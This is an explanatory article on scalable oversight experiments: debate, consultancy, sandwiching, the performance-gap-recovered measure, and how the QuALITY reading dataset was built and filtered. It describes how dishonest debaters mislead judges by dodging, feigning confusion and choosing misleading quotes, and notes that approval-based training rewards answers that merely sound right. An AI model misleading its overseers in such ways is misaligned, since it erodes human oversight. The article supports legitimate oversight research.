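# Building tasks with known answers that judges cannot easily check

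## Why oversight experiments need answers the judge cannot check

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for giving reliable feedback to AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Developers train chatbots by having people compare or score a model's answers, then pushing the model toward answers that score well. When people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) therefore call for supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. An experiment that tests whether a method achieves this needs questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone but whose answers the experimenter already knows.

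In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 adults in the UK worked through short medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice, to seek emergency care. Lying down in the dark sounds sensible for a bad headache, and a layperson who gets that advice cannot easily tell that it is dangerous.

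Given a whole scenario directly, the chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since superseded) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who searched the web or relied on what they knew. This was partly because participants left out symptoms, but they were also poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Ratings of trust are no better at separating good advice from bad. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 laypeople found AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as trustworthy as answers from doctors.

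Bean and colleagues could count these mistakes only because doctors had fixed the answers beforehand. Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that might explain each one. The combined list served as the ground truth, meaning the answer the experimenter treats as correct when scoring.

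### The conflict in the design

The judge is the person or model that must decide whether an answer is right. If the judge can check the answer alone, it will do well with or without an oversight method, so the experiment does not test the method. If nobody can check the answer, the experimenter cannot tell how well the judge did. Supervising a superhuman system poses this second problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in a footnote to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that ground truth will not exist for tasks that only superhuman models can do, and that they use it in their own experiments purely for scientific and evaluation purposes.

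Difficulty depends on who is answering, so experimenters can choose questions that the judge can't answer reliably but someone else can. Unaided accuracy is how often the judge is right without help, and ceiling accuracy is how often someone with full access, time or expertise is right on the same questions. The difference between them is the difficulty gap, and an oversight method is useful to the extent that it closes this gap.

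### Pixels and physics

The idea predates the terms now used for it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two debaters argue for opposing answers while a judge picks one. They hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side should tend to win even when the judge knows much less than either debater.

Irving and colleagues wanted to test this with debaters more capable than the judge, but in 2018 language models were too weak to debate. Instead, they gave the debaters more information than the judge. Two debating programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, while the judge saw nothing at first. One program claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, up to a total of four or six. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest program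 could choose misleading ones. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels.

With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of that advantage depended on requiring the liar to name its false digit at the start and stick to it. Without this rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The experiment shows that a judge with very limited information can benefit when opposing debaters choose what it sees. It provides little evidence about whether people can follow an argument, because no person acted as a judge.

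Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used human judges in the debates they describe in *Writeup* (2020). Working at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, they had human debaters argue over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. The judge could read the entire question but lacked an understanding of physics.

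Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about texts, with the judge limited to short quotes. They preferred physics because those debates depended on concepts that the judge found unfamiliar and confusing, a difficulty a real supervisor would also face. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. Early debates did not reliably meet this target, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or exploited vague wording.

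The write-up is also an early guide to choosing such questions. Smart, attentive judges should often get the question wrong, while debaters reliably get it right. The experimenters should be able to follow the whole argument, which is hard to combine with the first requirement, so they studied each problem for longer than the judges could. No single point should settle the question, and someone who understands the problem should see exactly one right answer. Questions failed this last condition more often than expected. While building the dishonest case, the team sometimes discovered that the question was underspecified and the "wrong" answer was fairly reasonable. A puzzle about slinkies had a different problem. Videos showed what the spring does, but neither debaters nor experimenters could readily explain why, so the debaters could argue only from the footage.

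Barnes and colleagues first planned to compare debate with what judges believed after reading a single explanation, which might support the right or the wrong answer. A similar comparison, called consultancy, later became standard. In consultancy, one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to convince the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time and use this as the baseline for debate, because it imitates the worst case of training on human approval, in which a persuasive expert argues unopposed.

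### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, generalized this sort of arrangement into a method called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group must get the model to perform as well as it would under the more capable group's supervision.

Bowman and colleagues describe the three parties. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack skills or knowledge they would need to do it or supervise it unaided. The model has most of the ability the task requires, but nobody can rely on it to use that ability. The experts can evaluate the result properly. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with Cotra's medical case, in which non-clinicians try to prompt or train a model to give only appropriate advice without ever consulting a clinician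 or a medical text.

The design strictly bans the non-experts from using any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts appear only at the end of each cycle, to evaluate what the non-experts achieved. Cotra's own examples were looser about the order. Software engineers would first train a coding model with their feedback, and people who cannot code would then try to match it. The ban matters because future supervisors of superhuman systems will have no experts above them to ask. If expert hints get into the work, a success shows only that experts can supervise the model, which was not in question.

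The non-experts work until they are convinced that the model is behaving well, and only afterward learn whether they were right. If they were wrong, the researchers improve the technique and try again. The researchers hope to find techniques that work on the first attempt, without experts checking the result afterward.

Sandwiching suited the models of 2021. They beat every human only at tasks like Go, where the rules supply a score and supervision is easy. On tasks such as giving advice, GPT-3 could plausibly outdo some people but not the best ones, so people less able than the model could supervise it and experts could grade the result. Cotra expected that a technique that worked across many subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, would probably keep working as models began to surpass the best experts. Sandwiching cannot test that extrapolation, because it relies on experts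 who are better than the model.

Few experiments keep all three parties (the non-expert, the model and the expert). In the first one, Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys in place of live experts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their non-expert wants a website but cannot specify it properly. To get a ground truth, they worked backward from real websites, writing a detailed requirements document for each and treating it as what the user had wanted all along. They then measured the share of those requirements that appeared in the document the user and the model produced together. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the share rose from 0.359 after free-form conversation to 0.554 after a structured series of multiple-choice and ranking questions. In the large-scale runs, however, one language model played the user and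 another did the expert's scoring. The simulated user had both the full requirements document and a description of the non-expert it should play, so its ignorance was partly acted. Zhou and colleagues did check the simulation against real users.

### Measuring how much of the gap closes

A judge who reaches 70% with help has done well if experts reach 72%, and less well if experts reach 99%. Researchers therefore often report the share of the difficulty gap that a method recovers:

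$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{assisted accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}$$

Suppose a judge is right 50% of the time alone and 70% of the time with help, and experts are right 90% of the time. The help has recovered 20 of the 40 points between the judge and the experts, which gives a score of one half. A score of zero means the help made no difference, one means the judge matched the experts, and a negative score means the help made the judge worse. This measure is usually called performance gap recovered, a name that comes from experiments by Burns and colleagues that used a weak model in place of a human supervisor.

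The share of the gap recovered is unreliable when the gap, which is its denominator, is small. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by four or five points. That changes the share recovered by about 0.11 if the gap is 40 points, but by more than 0.5 if the gap is 8 points, before counting any error in the other two accuracies. As the gap approaches zero, the ratio can take any value. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports this problem in practice and addresses it by averaging the accuracy scores first and taking the ratio once, instead of averaging many unstable ratios.

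Testing on more questions helps. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4 and the ceiling model 19.6 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On 5,000 problems, they scored 9.34 and 20.12, so the gap grew from 8.2 points to 10.8. A model scoring 15 on both sets would have recovered 44% of the gap on the small set and 53% on the large one.

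Even when the gap is wide, an uncertain ceiling makes it hard to tell how much of the gap debate recovers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they could not read. The judges were right 60% of the time unaided and 88% of the time after debates between models that had the text. Khan and colleagues did not measure how well people do on those questions when they can read the story. They borrowed a figure of 89% from earlier work on QuALITY, the dataset that supplied the questions, and called it a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. With a ceiling of 89%, debate recovered 0.97 of the gap, but if the true ceiling is 100%, it recovered only 0.70. The same judgments could therefore mean that debate nearly closes the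 gap or that it leaves almost a third of it open, so the raw accuracies should be reported alongside the ratio.

### Ways of making a gap

Experimenters can handicap a judge by allowing only a few minutes to read a long story, or by showing only quotes from it. Both methods create an information gap, but most of it would close if the judge had the full text and time to read it. Michael and colleagues let debaters reveal more of the story in every round. An endless debate would have revealed all of it, so they lowered the judge's score for each extra round.

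Other experiments let the judge see everything and rely on a skill gap, meaning that the judge knows less or reasons less well. In the physics puzzles, the gap came from missing knowledge, as it does with exam questions outside the judge's field. When a small model judges a larger one, the gap comes from weaker ability. Skill gaps are harder to arrange because the experimenter needs somebody who reliably knows the answer, but they remain even when the judge has the source text.

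Experimenters can avoid searching for an expert by planting a flaw. They put an error into an otherwise good answer and ask the judge to find it. Because they know where the error is, they have the ground truth, provided the answer contained no other errors to begin with.

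## Selecting reading questions with a 45-second test: the QuALITY dataset

The story questions in the debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues at New York University built the dataset, described in *QuALITY* (2021), to test whether language models could understand texts longer than most models of the time could process. It also suits oversight experiments, because people can usually answer the questions after reading the text carefully but often can't when they are rushed. An experimenter can therefore use the same person as a weak judge or as an expert by changing how much reading time they get.

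### From the writer to the label

One QuALITY question asks how someone called Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The correct option is that she regrets reacting before watching all of it. In the wrong options, she sees it as a last chance to bond with her father, is upset that it glorifies the military, or is frustrated that it tokenizes a Mexican family.

A freelance writer wrote the question after reading the whole text. Pang and colleagues hired 22 such writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks), and Pang and colleagues put the average reading time at 25 minutes. Three quarters of the texts are stories from the free online library Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. For each text, two writers each wrote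 ten questions with four answer options.

The next step, speed validation, tested whether skimming the text was enough to answer a question. Five people read the question and its options for as long as they liked, then pressed a button to reveal the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. A blank counted as a wrong answer. On the Chevrolet question, a reader who searched for the brand name could have found Sara's first reaction and missed her regret.

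These readers were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the 148 people who took a qualifying test, 45 passed. They earned a bonus for each correct answer. One question in ten was a check that an attentive person could answer in time, for instance by searching for a quotation to see who said it. The readers got 83.8% of the checks right but only 48.2% of the writers' questions, so lack of effort does not explain most of their mistakes.

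In untimed validation, other people read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it. Three people did this for each question in the training set, and five for each question in the development and test sets. They also rated whether the question was answerable and unambiguous, how much of the text a reader needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting. They earned $0.50 for each question on which their answer and their rating of the question's clarity both matched the majority.

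The untimed readers and the question's writer each get one vote, and the option with more than half the votes is the ground truth. Pang and colleagues kept a question if more than half of the untimed readers chose that option and more than half called the question answerable and unambiguous. A kept question is HARD if fewer than half of the timed readers got it right, which means at most two of five. The rest are EASY. Of the 7,620 questions written, 6,737 were kept, and 3,360 of those are HARD, including the one about Sara.

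Writers were paid extra for questions that met the standard for the HARD label. They earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for each question that most untimed readers answered as the writer intended and found unambiguous, but that most timed readers missed. Broken or obscure questions would not earn the bonus because untimed readers would have trouble with them too, and simple lookups would not earn it because timed readers would find the answer. On average, 4.2 questions out of ten earned the bonus. After each round, writers received feedback on how their questions had done, including which wrong options readers found most tempting.

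The whole process cost $9.10 per question, including the money spent on questions that failed validation. The full dataset cost about $61,000, or $18 per HARD question if the experimenter can't use the EASY ones.

### Why they tested people instead of models

Speed validation adapts an older method in which people write questions to fool a model. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators looked for examples that a model would misclassify but another person would classify correctly. Pang and colleagues replaced the model with people reading under a 45-second time limit.

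Part of their reason was that models were still weak on these texts. The best model they tested in 2021 answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, and some scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Writers would have learned little about what makes a question difficult by fooling such models, but they could imagine what a hurried human reader would overlook.

Choosing questions that a particular model fails also skews the test. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that a new model can then rank above the old one merely by making different mistakes, because the questions that would expose those mistakes were left out when the old model got them right. The selection can also remove all the questions that test a skill the old model had mastered. Difficulty for hurried people seems to carry over to other models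 better than difficulty for one model does. Every model on the *QuALITY* leaderboard as of September 2024 scored lower on HARD questions than on the full test set.

The 45-second test has a further advantage for oversight research because the judge is often a person too. How well hurried readers do on a question is a reasonable first guess at how well a judge with little reading time will do on it unaided.

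Bowman and Dahl's objection still applies in part, though, because HARD questions are the ones that these particular readers missed with the search tactics they had at the time. Accuracy in speed validation rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because readers found better ways to search, so a question labeled HARD early on might have been labeled EASY a few rounds later.

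### How much of the label is luck

Five readers are a small sample, and the size of the resulting error is easy to calculate. Suppose a timed reader drawn from the pool has a chance $p$ of answering a given question correctly. If the five readers answer independently, the number of correct answers, $X$, follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

The question is HARD if $X$ is 0, 1 or 2. For a question that each reader has a 60% chance of getting right, the probability of this is

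$$P(X\le 2)=0.4^5+5(0.6)(0.4)^4+10(0.6)^2(0.4)^3\approx 0.010+0.077+0.230=0.317$$

About 32% of such questions therefore end up as HARD, even though hurried readers get them right more often than not. Errors in the other direction are rarer. If the readers have no idea and guess among the four options, $p$ is 0.25, and the chance that three or more of them are right is

$$P(X\ge 3)=10(0.25)^3(0.75)^2+5(0.25)^4(0.75)+0.25^5\approx 0.088+0.015+0.001=0.104$$

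About 10% of questions that skimming cannot answer at all therefore end up as EASY.

Pang and colleagues released all five timed answers for every question outside the test set, so an experimenter who wants fewer false HARD labels can set a stricter cutoff. The table compares the original rule with one that allows at most one of the five answers to be correct.

| Chance that a timed reader is right | HARD if at most two of five are right | HARD if at most one of five is right |
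|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 90% | 63% |
| 40% | 68% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 32% | 9% |
| 70% | 16% | 3% |
| 80% | 6% | 1% |

The stricter rule removes most of the questions that hurried readers can usually answer, but it also discards more than a third of the questions they can only guess at. Using more timed readers per question would reduce both errors but cost more.

The five-reader rule labels 49.9% of the questions HARD, but it would label 53% HARD even if every question had the same 48.2% chance of a correct timed answer, so the share alone does not show that the questions differ in difficulty. The label also depends heavily on the round, because the readers improved over time. A question of exactly average difficulty would have had a 69% chance of being labeled HARD in the first round and a 35% chance in the last. Better evidence that the label reflects difficulty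 is that people and models who had no part in assigning it do worse on HARD questions.

Luck in the selection also makes HARD questions look harder than they are. In the same imaginary dataset, where every question has a 48.2% chance of a correct answer, the timed readers would have got only 31% of the HARD questions right. New readers would get 48.2% of them right, because these questions are no harder than the rest. An oversight experiment therefore has to measure unaided accuracy again with new judges. If it relied on the original timed answers, some of this increase would look like a benefit of the oversight method.

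For the later dataset *LongBench v2* (2024), Bai, Tu and colleagues accepted more of this noise to reduce reviewing. They collected 503 questions about texts of up to two million words, and sent a question back to its writer if three language models all answered it correctly or if a single human reviewer did so within 3 minutes. If 80% of reviewers could answer a question in that time, it would get past one reviewer 20% of the time, whereas five timed readers would mark it HARD only 6% of the time.

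### What makes a HARD question difficult

Pang and colleagues wanted questions that require an understanding of the text as a whole, but the ratings from untimed readers are only modest evidence that they succeeded. Readers judged that a question required at least a third of the text in 26.1% of ratings on HARD questions and 21.7% on EASY ones. They judged that it required at least a long paragraph or two in 81.3% and 73.9% of ratings, respectively. In the other 18.7% of ratings on HARD questions, they judged that a sentence or two was enough.

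The context ratings are very noisy. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than expected by chance. Its median was 0.12 for the context ratings, compared with 0.71 for the answers themselves. Such noise tends to hide real differences, so HARD questions may require more of the text than the ratings indicate. Still, how much of the text a question requires seems to be only part of the explanation.

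Tempting wrong options probably also explain part of the difficulty. Writers earned more when hurried readers chose wrongly, and they got feedback on which wrong options worked. A model that saw the questions and options but never the text scored 43.3% on the full test set and 38.2% on the HARD questions, compared with 55.4% and 46.1% for the same type of model given excerpts from the text. How widely the evidence is scattered through a story makes no difference to a model that cannot see the story, so some of the difficulty must come from the questions and options (or from mistakes in the answer key).

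Some questions are merely slow to answer. One asks which of four things is *not* a reason for a narrator's skepticism about a character named Gorb, so a reader may have to check several claims in 40 seconds. Pang and colleagues sorted a sample of 500 questions by hand. Of the 19 questions in this negative form, 13 were HARD, compared with 3 of the 15 that asked the reader to finish a phrase. These counts are small, and the broader sorting by question word (what, why, how and so on) showed no clear relation to difficulty.

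The type of text matters more. Of the questions on Project Gutenberg stories, 54.7% are HARD, compared with 40.0% for articles from the magazine *Slate* and 26.2% for the remaining texts. General knowledge may help readers answer questions about an article on politics or economics, but it doesn't help with an invented plot. Both debate teams used only the Gutenberg stories for this reason. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges began with between 45% and 55% confidence in each of the two answers.

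Why a question is hard affects what an oversight experiment tests. One well-chosen quotation may be enough for a judge torn between the right answer and a clever distractor, but if the answer depends on how a character changes over 5,000 words, the judge needs help weighing many pieces of evidence. Michael and colleagues tried to avoid questions that a single quotation could resolve by restricting their results to questions that untimed readers had rated as needing more than a sentence or two. Raters agreed so little about this that the filter must have been rough.

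### How far to trust the answer key

To measure ceiling accuracy, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three for each question, and took the majority answer. It matched the key on 93.5% of these questions overall, 97.0% of the EASY ones and 89.1% of the HARD ones. Khan and colleagues later used the HARD figure, rounded to 89%, as their expert ceiling. A single reader would probably do somewhat worse, since this figure is based on the majority answer of three people.

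The three percentages imply that the sample contained about 165 HARD questions, and that the panel disagreed with the key on about 18 of them. With so few questions, the true rate of agreement on HARD questions could plausibly be between 84% and 94%. The difference between HARD and EASY is nearly eight points, about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Careful readers may do worse on HARD questions because those questions are more difficult, but speed validation also concentrates answer-key errors among them. If the key is wrong, a timed reader who finds the right answer is counted as having missed it, which makes the question look difficult. Suppose 3% of all questions had a wrong key, and a timed reader had a 20% chance of choosing the option marked correct. About 94% of the questions with wrong keys would be labeled HARD. Nearly 6% of HARD questions would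 then have a wrong key, compared with less than half a percent of EASY ones. The actual error rate is unknown, but this concentration is a concern for oversight experiments, because they mostly use HARD questions and a judge who picks the right answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

The answer key may be unreliable in places. It differs from the writer's own answer on 274 of the 7,620 questions, or about 4%. Individual raters called HARD questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, against 95.1% for EASY ones. Voting on answers also does little to catch ambiguous questions. If two options were equally defensible and everyone picked between them at random, three readers and the writer would still produce a majority 63% of the time, and five readers and the writer would do so 69% of the time. Catching such questions therefore depends largely on the separate clarity ratings.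 Pang and colleagues also replaced the answers of any untimed reader who disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of a text's questions. This removes answers from people who misunderstood the text, but it may also remove some legitimate disagreement.

Even so, QuALITY's answer key compares well with that of an older reading test. *EMBRACE* (2023) cites a finding that human judges unanimously agreed that 18% of questions in the exam-based dataset RACE had no unique correct answer. In QuALITY, the new readers marked 98.5% of questions as answerable and unambiguous, though the comparison is only approximate because the two checks used different procedures. For LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues checked 70 questions themselves and found 68 completely correct. However, their reviewers saw the writer's answer and evidence before judging the answer, so the key had less independent support than QuALITY's.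 Bai and colleagues also stopped human readers at 15 minutes, when accuracy was 53.7%, so they did not measure how accurate readers could be without a time limit.

The debate researchers added their own requirements to the HARD label. Khan and colleagues required that all the untimed readers answered correctly and called the question unambiguous, and that the writer's answer matched the key. They also required an average context rating of at least 1.5, on a scale where 1 means a sentence or two and 4 means most or all of the text. Michael and colleagues also required every untimed reader to be right, but 59% of their questions came from the training set, where that usually means three people. If each untimed reader has an 80% chance of agreeing with the key, a question passes a unanimous vote of three 51% of the time and a unanimous vote of five 33% of the time.

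These rules make the ground truth more reliable but don't change the timed test, which a question still passes if at most two of five readers answer it correctly. Some questions that most hurried readers could answer therefore still pass. This is a serious problem if the judge will also skim the story, but a much smaller one if the judge never sees it.

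## Limiting what the judge can read: time limits and hidden passages

An experimenter who turns QuALITY into an oversight test has to decide how much of the story the judge may see and who will help the judge. In 2022, researchers at New York University, several of whom had built the dataset, gave judges the whole story for a short time and found that arguments from two opposing sides did not help. In 2023, they hid the story, so that judges saw only what the debaters quoted, and found that debate did better than a single adviser. Several other things changed between the experiments, so hiding the story may not fully explain the different results.

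### Ninety seconds with the story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer qualified if at least three of the five timed readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it as the best distractor. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for the options they received. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each from the story. Because wrong answers are harder to defend, writers earned $0.50 for each judge they persuaded to choose a wrong answer and $0.10 for each judge they persuaded to choose a correct one.

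The judges were 194 crowdworkers. They read the question and both options for as long as they liked, then started a timer that gave them 90 seconds with the story and another 30 to choose an answer. Parrish and colleagues compared three groups of judges. The first had only the story. The second also had the snippets for both options, and could click on one to jump to that place in the text. The third had the story, the snippets and the arguments. The table shows how often judges were right, split by which readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

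| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, even though writers had picked half of them to support a wrong answer. With the arguments added, accuracy was slightly lower in every row. In a follow-up survey, judges who said they read the snippets had been more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no difference. Of the 91 judges who replied, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading.

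The snippets probably helped because a judge with 90 seconds and 5,000 words mainly needs to know where to look. An argument doesn't help with that, and reading it takes time the judge could spend on the story. Parrish and colleagues had tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a separate group of judges and found almost no difference in accuracy, but they still described the time limit as "more artificial than we'd like".

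Most judges didn't use all their time. The median judge finished in 69 seconds with the story alone and in under a minute with snippets or arguments. Pay may have been one reason, since judges earned more per hour by finishing early, and a longer limit makes little difference to people with that incentive. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, so someone who was right 65% of the time made $16.40 an hour at 90 seconds per question and $24.60 at 60 seconds.

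The design also left little room for improvement. Judges with only the story were already right about two thirds of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. Even if careful readers were always right, the difficulty gap would be only 30 to 38 points, and part of it would come from mistakes that more searching could fix.

### Five minutes and a rebuttal

The arguments in that study did not respond to each other, so a false claim could go unanswered. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments. The new writers could include more snippets if they wanted to.

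One question is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's plea that the passengers not hurt themselves, because its masters would be displeased, and infers that these masters are bounty hunters. The other side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who had the story open could check this by searching for "bounty" and would then hardly need either argument.

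This time the judges had five minutes for each judgment. Parrish and colleagues based the limit on a pilot with 32 freelancers, from which they kept the better-performing half. Those judges had taken a median of 73 seconds over the first arguments or snippets before they could see the story, and 117 seconds once they could see it. The 90 seconds allowed in the earlier study had therefore been tight for anyone who wanted to read everything.

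Judges answered twice, after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. A comparison group saw the same snippets without the arguments. Both groups answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the simple incentive, a fully confident answer won $0.60 if right and lost $0.60 if wrong, while abstaining earned $0.15. These payments made abstaining worthwhile below about 60% confidence. Parrish and colleagues later changed the payments to raise that threshold to 75%.

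| Incentive and condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, snippets only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple, with arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Stricter, snippets only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Stricter, with arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

These are the second judgments. After the opening arguments alone, judges under the simple incentive were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only snippets, so the rebuttals didn't help either. Under the stricter incentive, judges with and without arguments both got about 83% of the questions they chose to answer right. None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

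Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this result. Parrish and colleagues graded a sample of the arguments, and every type averaged above 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to answer. The researchers suspected that the questions were the problem. Some asked for an interpretation, such as a story's mood, and both answers could be partly right. A rebuttal can expose a false claim about the plot, but it is much less useful when the two sides agree on the facts and disagree about which description fits better.

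### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. The judge saw the question, two answers, the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. The software highlighted verbatim quotations, so a debater could choose misleading passages but not invent them.

Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The two debaters together could reveal 500 characters per round, or 1.8% of the average 27,700-character story. A consultant, who argues alone, got twice the allowance so that judges in both conditions could receive the same amount of text per round. By the time the judge stopped, human debaters had revealed 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants 5.8%.

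For each HARD question they kept, Michael and colleagues used the wrong answer that untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor. These readers had read the whole story, so they could pick an option that someone could defend with evidence from the text. A single quotation might be enough to refute an option that had only fooled people who were skimming.

Khan and colleagues chose wrong answers in the same way and found that the choice mattered even more when the debaters were models. Chatbots trained to be honest sometimes concede when they have to defend a plainly false answer. The judge then picks the right answer easily, and debate seems to work even though no real debate took place. Long stories make concessions less common because they contain quotations that can support either side.

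Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge was little help to the judges. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few judges were likely to have read them. In 97% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's starting probability for each answer was between 35% and 65%. Unaided accuracy was therefore close to 50%, well below the 63% to 70% accuracy of judges who had 90 seconds with the story.

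Hiding the text is less reliable when the judge is a model, because the stories are in the public domain and may be in its training data. The options can also give away the answer. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports that a model shown only the question and two options was right 67.2% of the time before any training on the task. Khan and colleagues selected questions more strictly and measured 48% for GPT-4-Turbo. This kind of blind test is easy to run and shows whether the information gap is real for a particular judge.

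Experiments are easier to interpret when judges start out nearly undecided, but real supervisors often have opinions beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on people who already held beliefs about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between AI systems, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate kept its advantage in this study despite the judges' prior beliefs, but the gain was much smaller than in experiments where judges start out knowing nothing.

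### The price of another round

Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, and built the charge for extra rounds into this scoring rule:

$$S=\log_2(p)-0.05t$$

Here $p$ is the probability the judge ends up giving the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives 50% immediately scores $-1$. A judge who continues twice and ends with 80% on the correct answer scores $\log_2(0.8)-0.10\approx-0.42$. If the 80% is on the wrong answer, $p$ is 0.2 and the score is about $-2.42$.

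Confident mistakes are so costly that judges do best by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a judge is 80% sure. Reporting 80% gives an expected score, before the charge for rounds, of

$$0.8\log_2(0.8)+0.2\log_2(0.2)\approx-0.72$$

Exaggerating to 95% lowers the expected score to about $-0.92$, because the penalty is much larger in the one case in five where the judge is wrong.

The same judge can work out whether another round is worth its penalty of 0.05. Suppose the round has a 75% chance of raising their confidence to 90% and a 25% chance of reducing it to 50%. Their expected score is $-0.47$ in the first case and $-1$ in the second, which averages to $-0.60$. That is a gain of 0.12 over stopping now, so the judge should continue. If the round would instead move their confidence to 85% or 75%, with equal chances, the gain would be about 0.01 and they should stop.

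Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to their side. It included no penalty for length, because a penalty would have encouraged losing debaters to give up early. Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of these scores and competed on leaderboards.

### Debate against consultancy

Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and six were members of the research team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The difference is narrowly significant (p = 0.04), but the test treats the sessions as independent even though many shared a story or a judge. The consultancies also started months after the debates, with a changing group of participants. Michael and colleagues used partial controls to check whether these differences affected the results,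 but couldn't use random assignment to rule that out.

Debaters, who had read the story, were asked whether the official answer was correct. They doubted about 3% of the answers and found another 10% ambiguous, which suggests a ceiling on judge accuracy of about 92.5%. Debate recovered 80% of the gap between unaided accuracy, which was 50%, and this ceiling. Consultancy recovered 56%.

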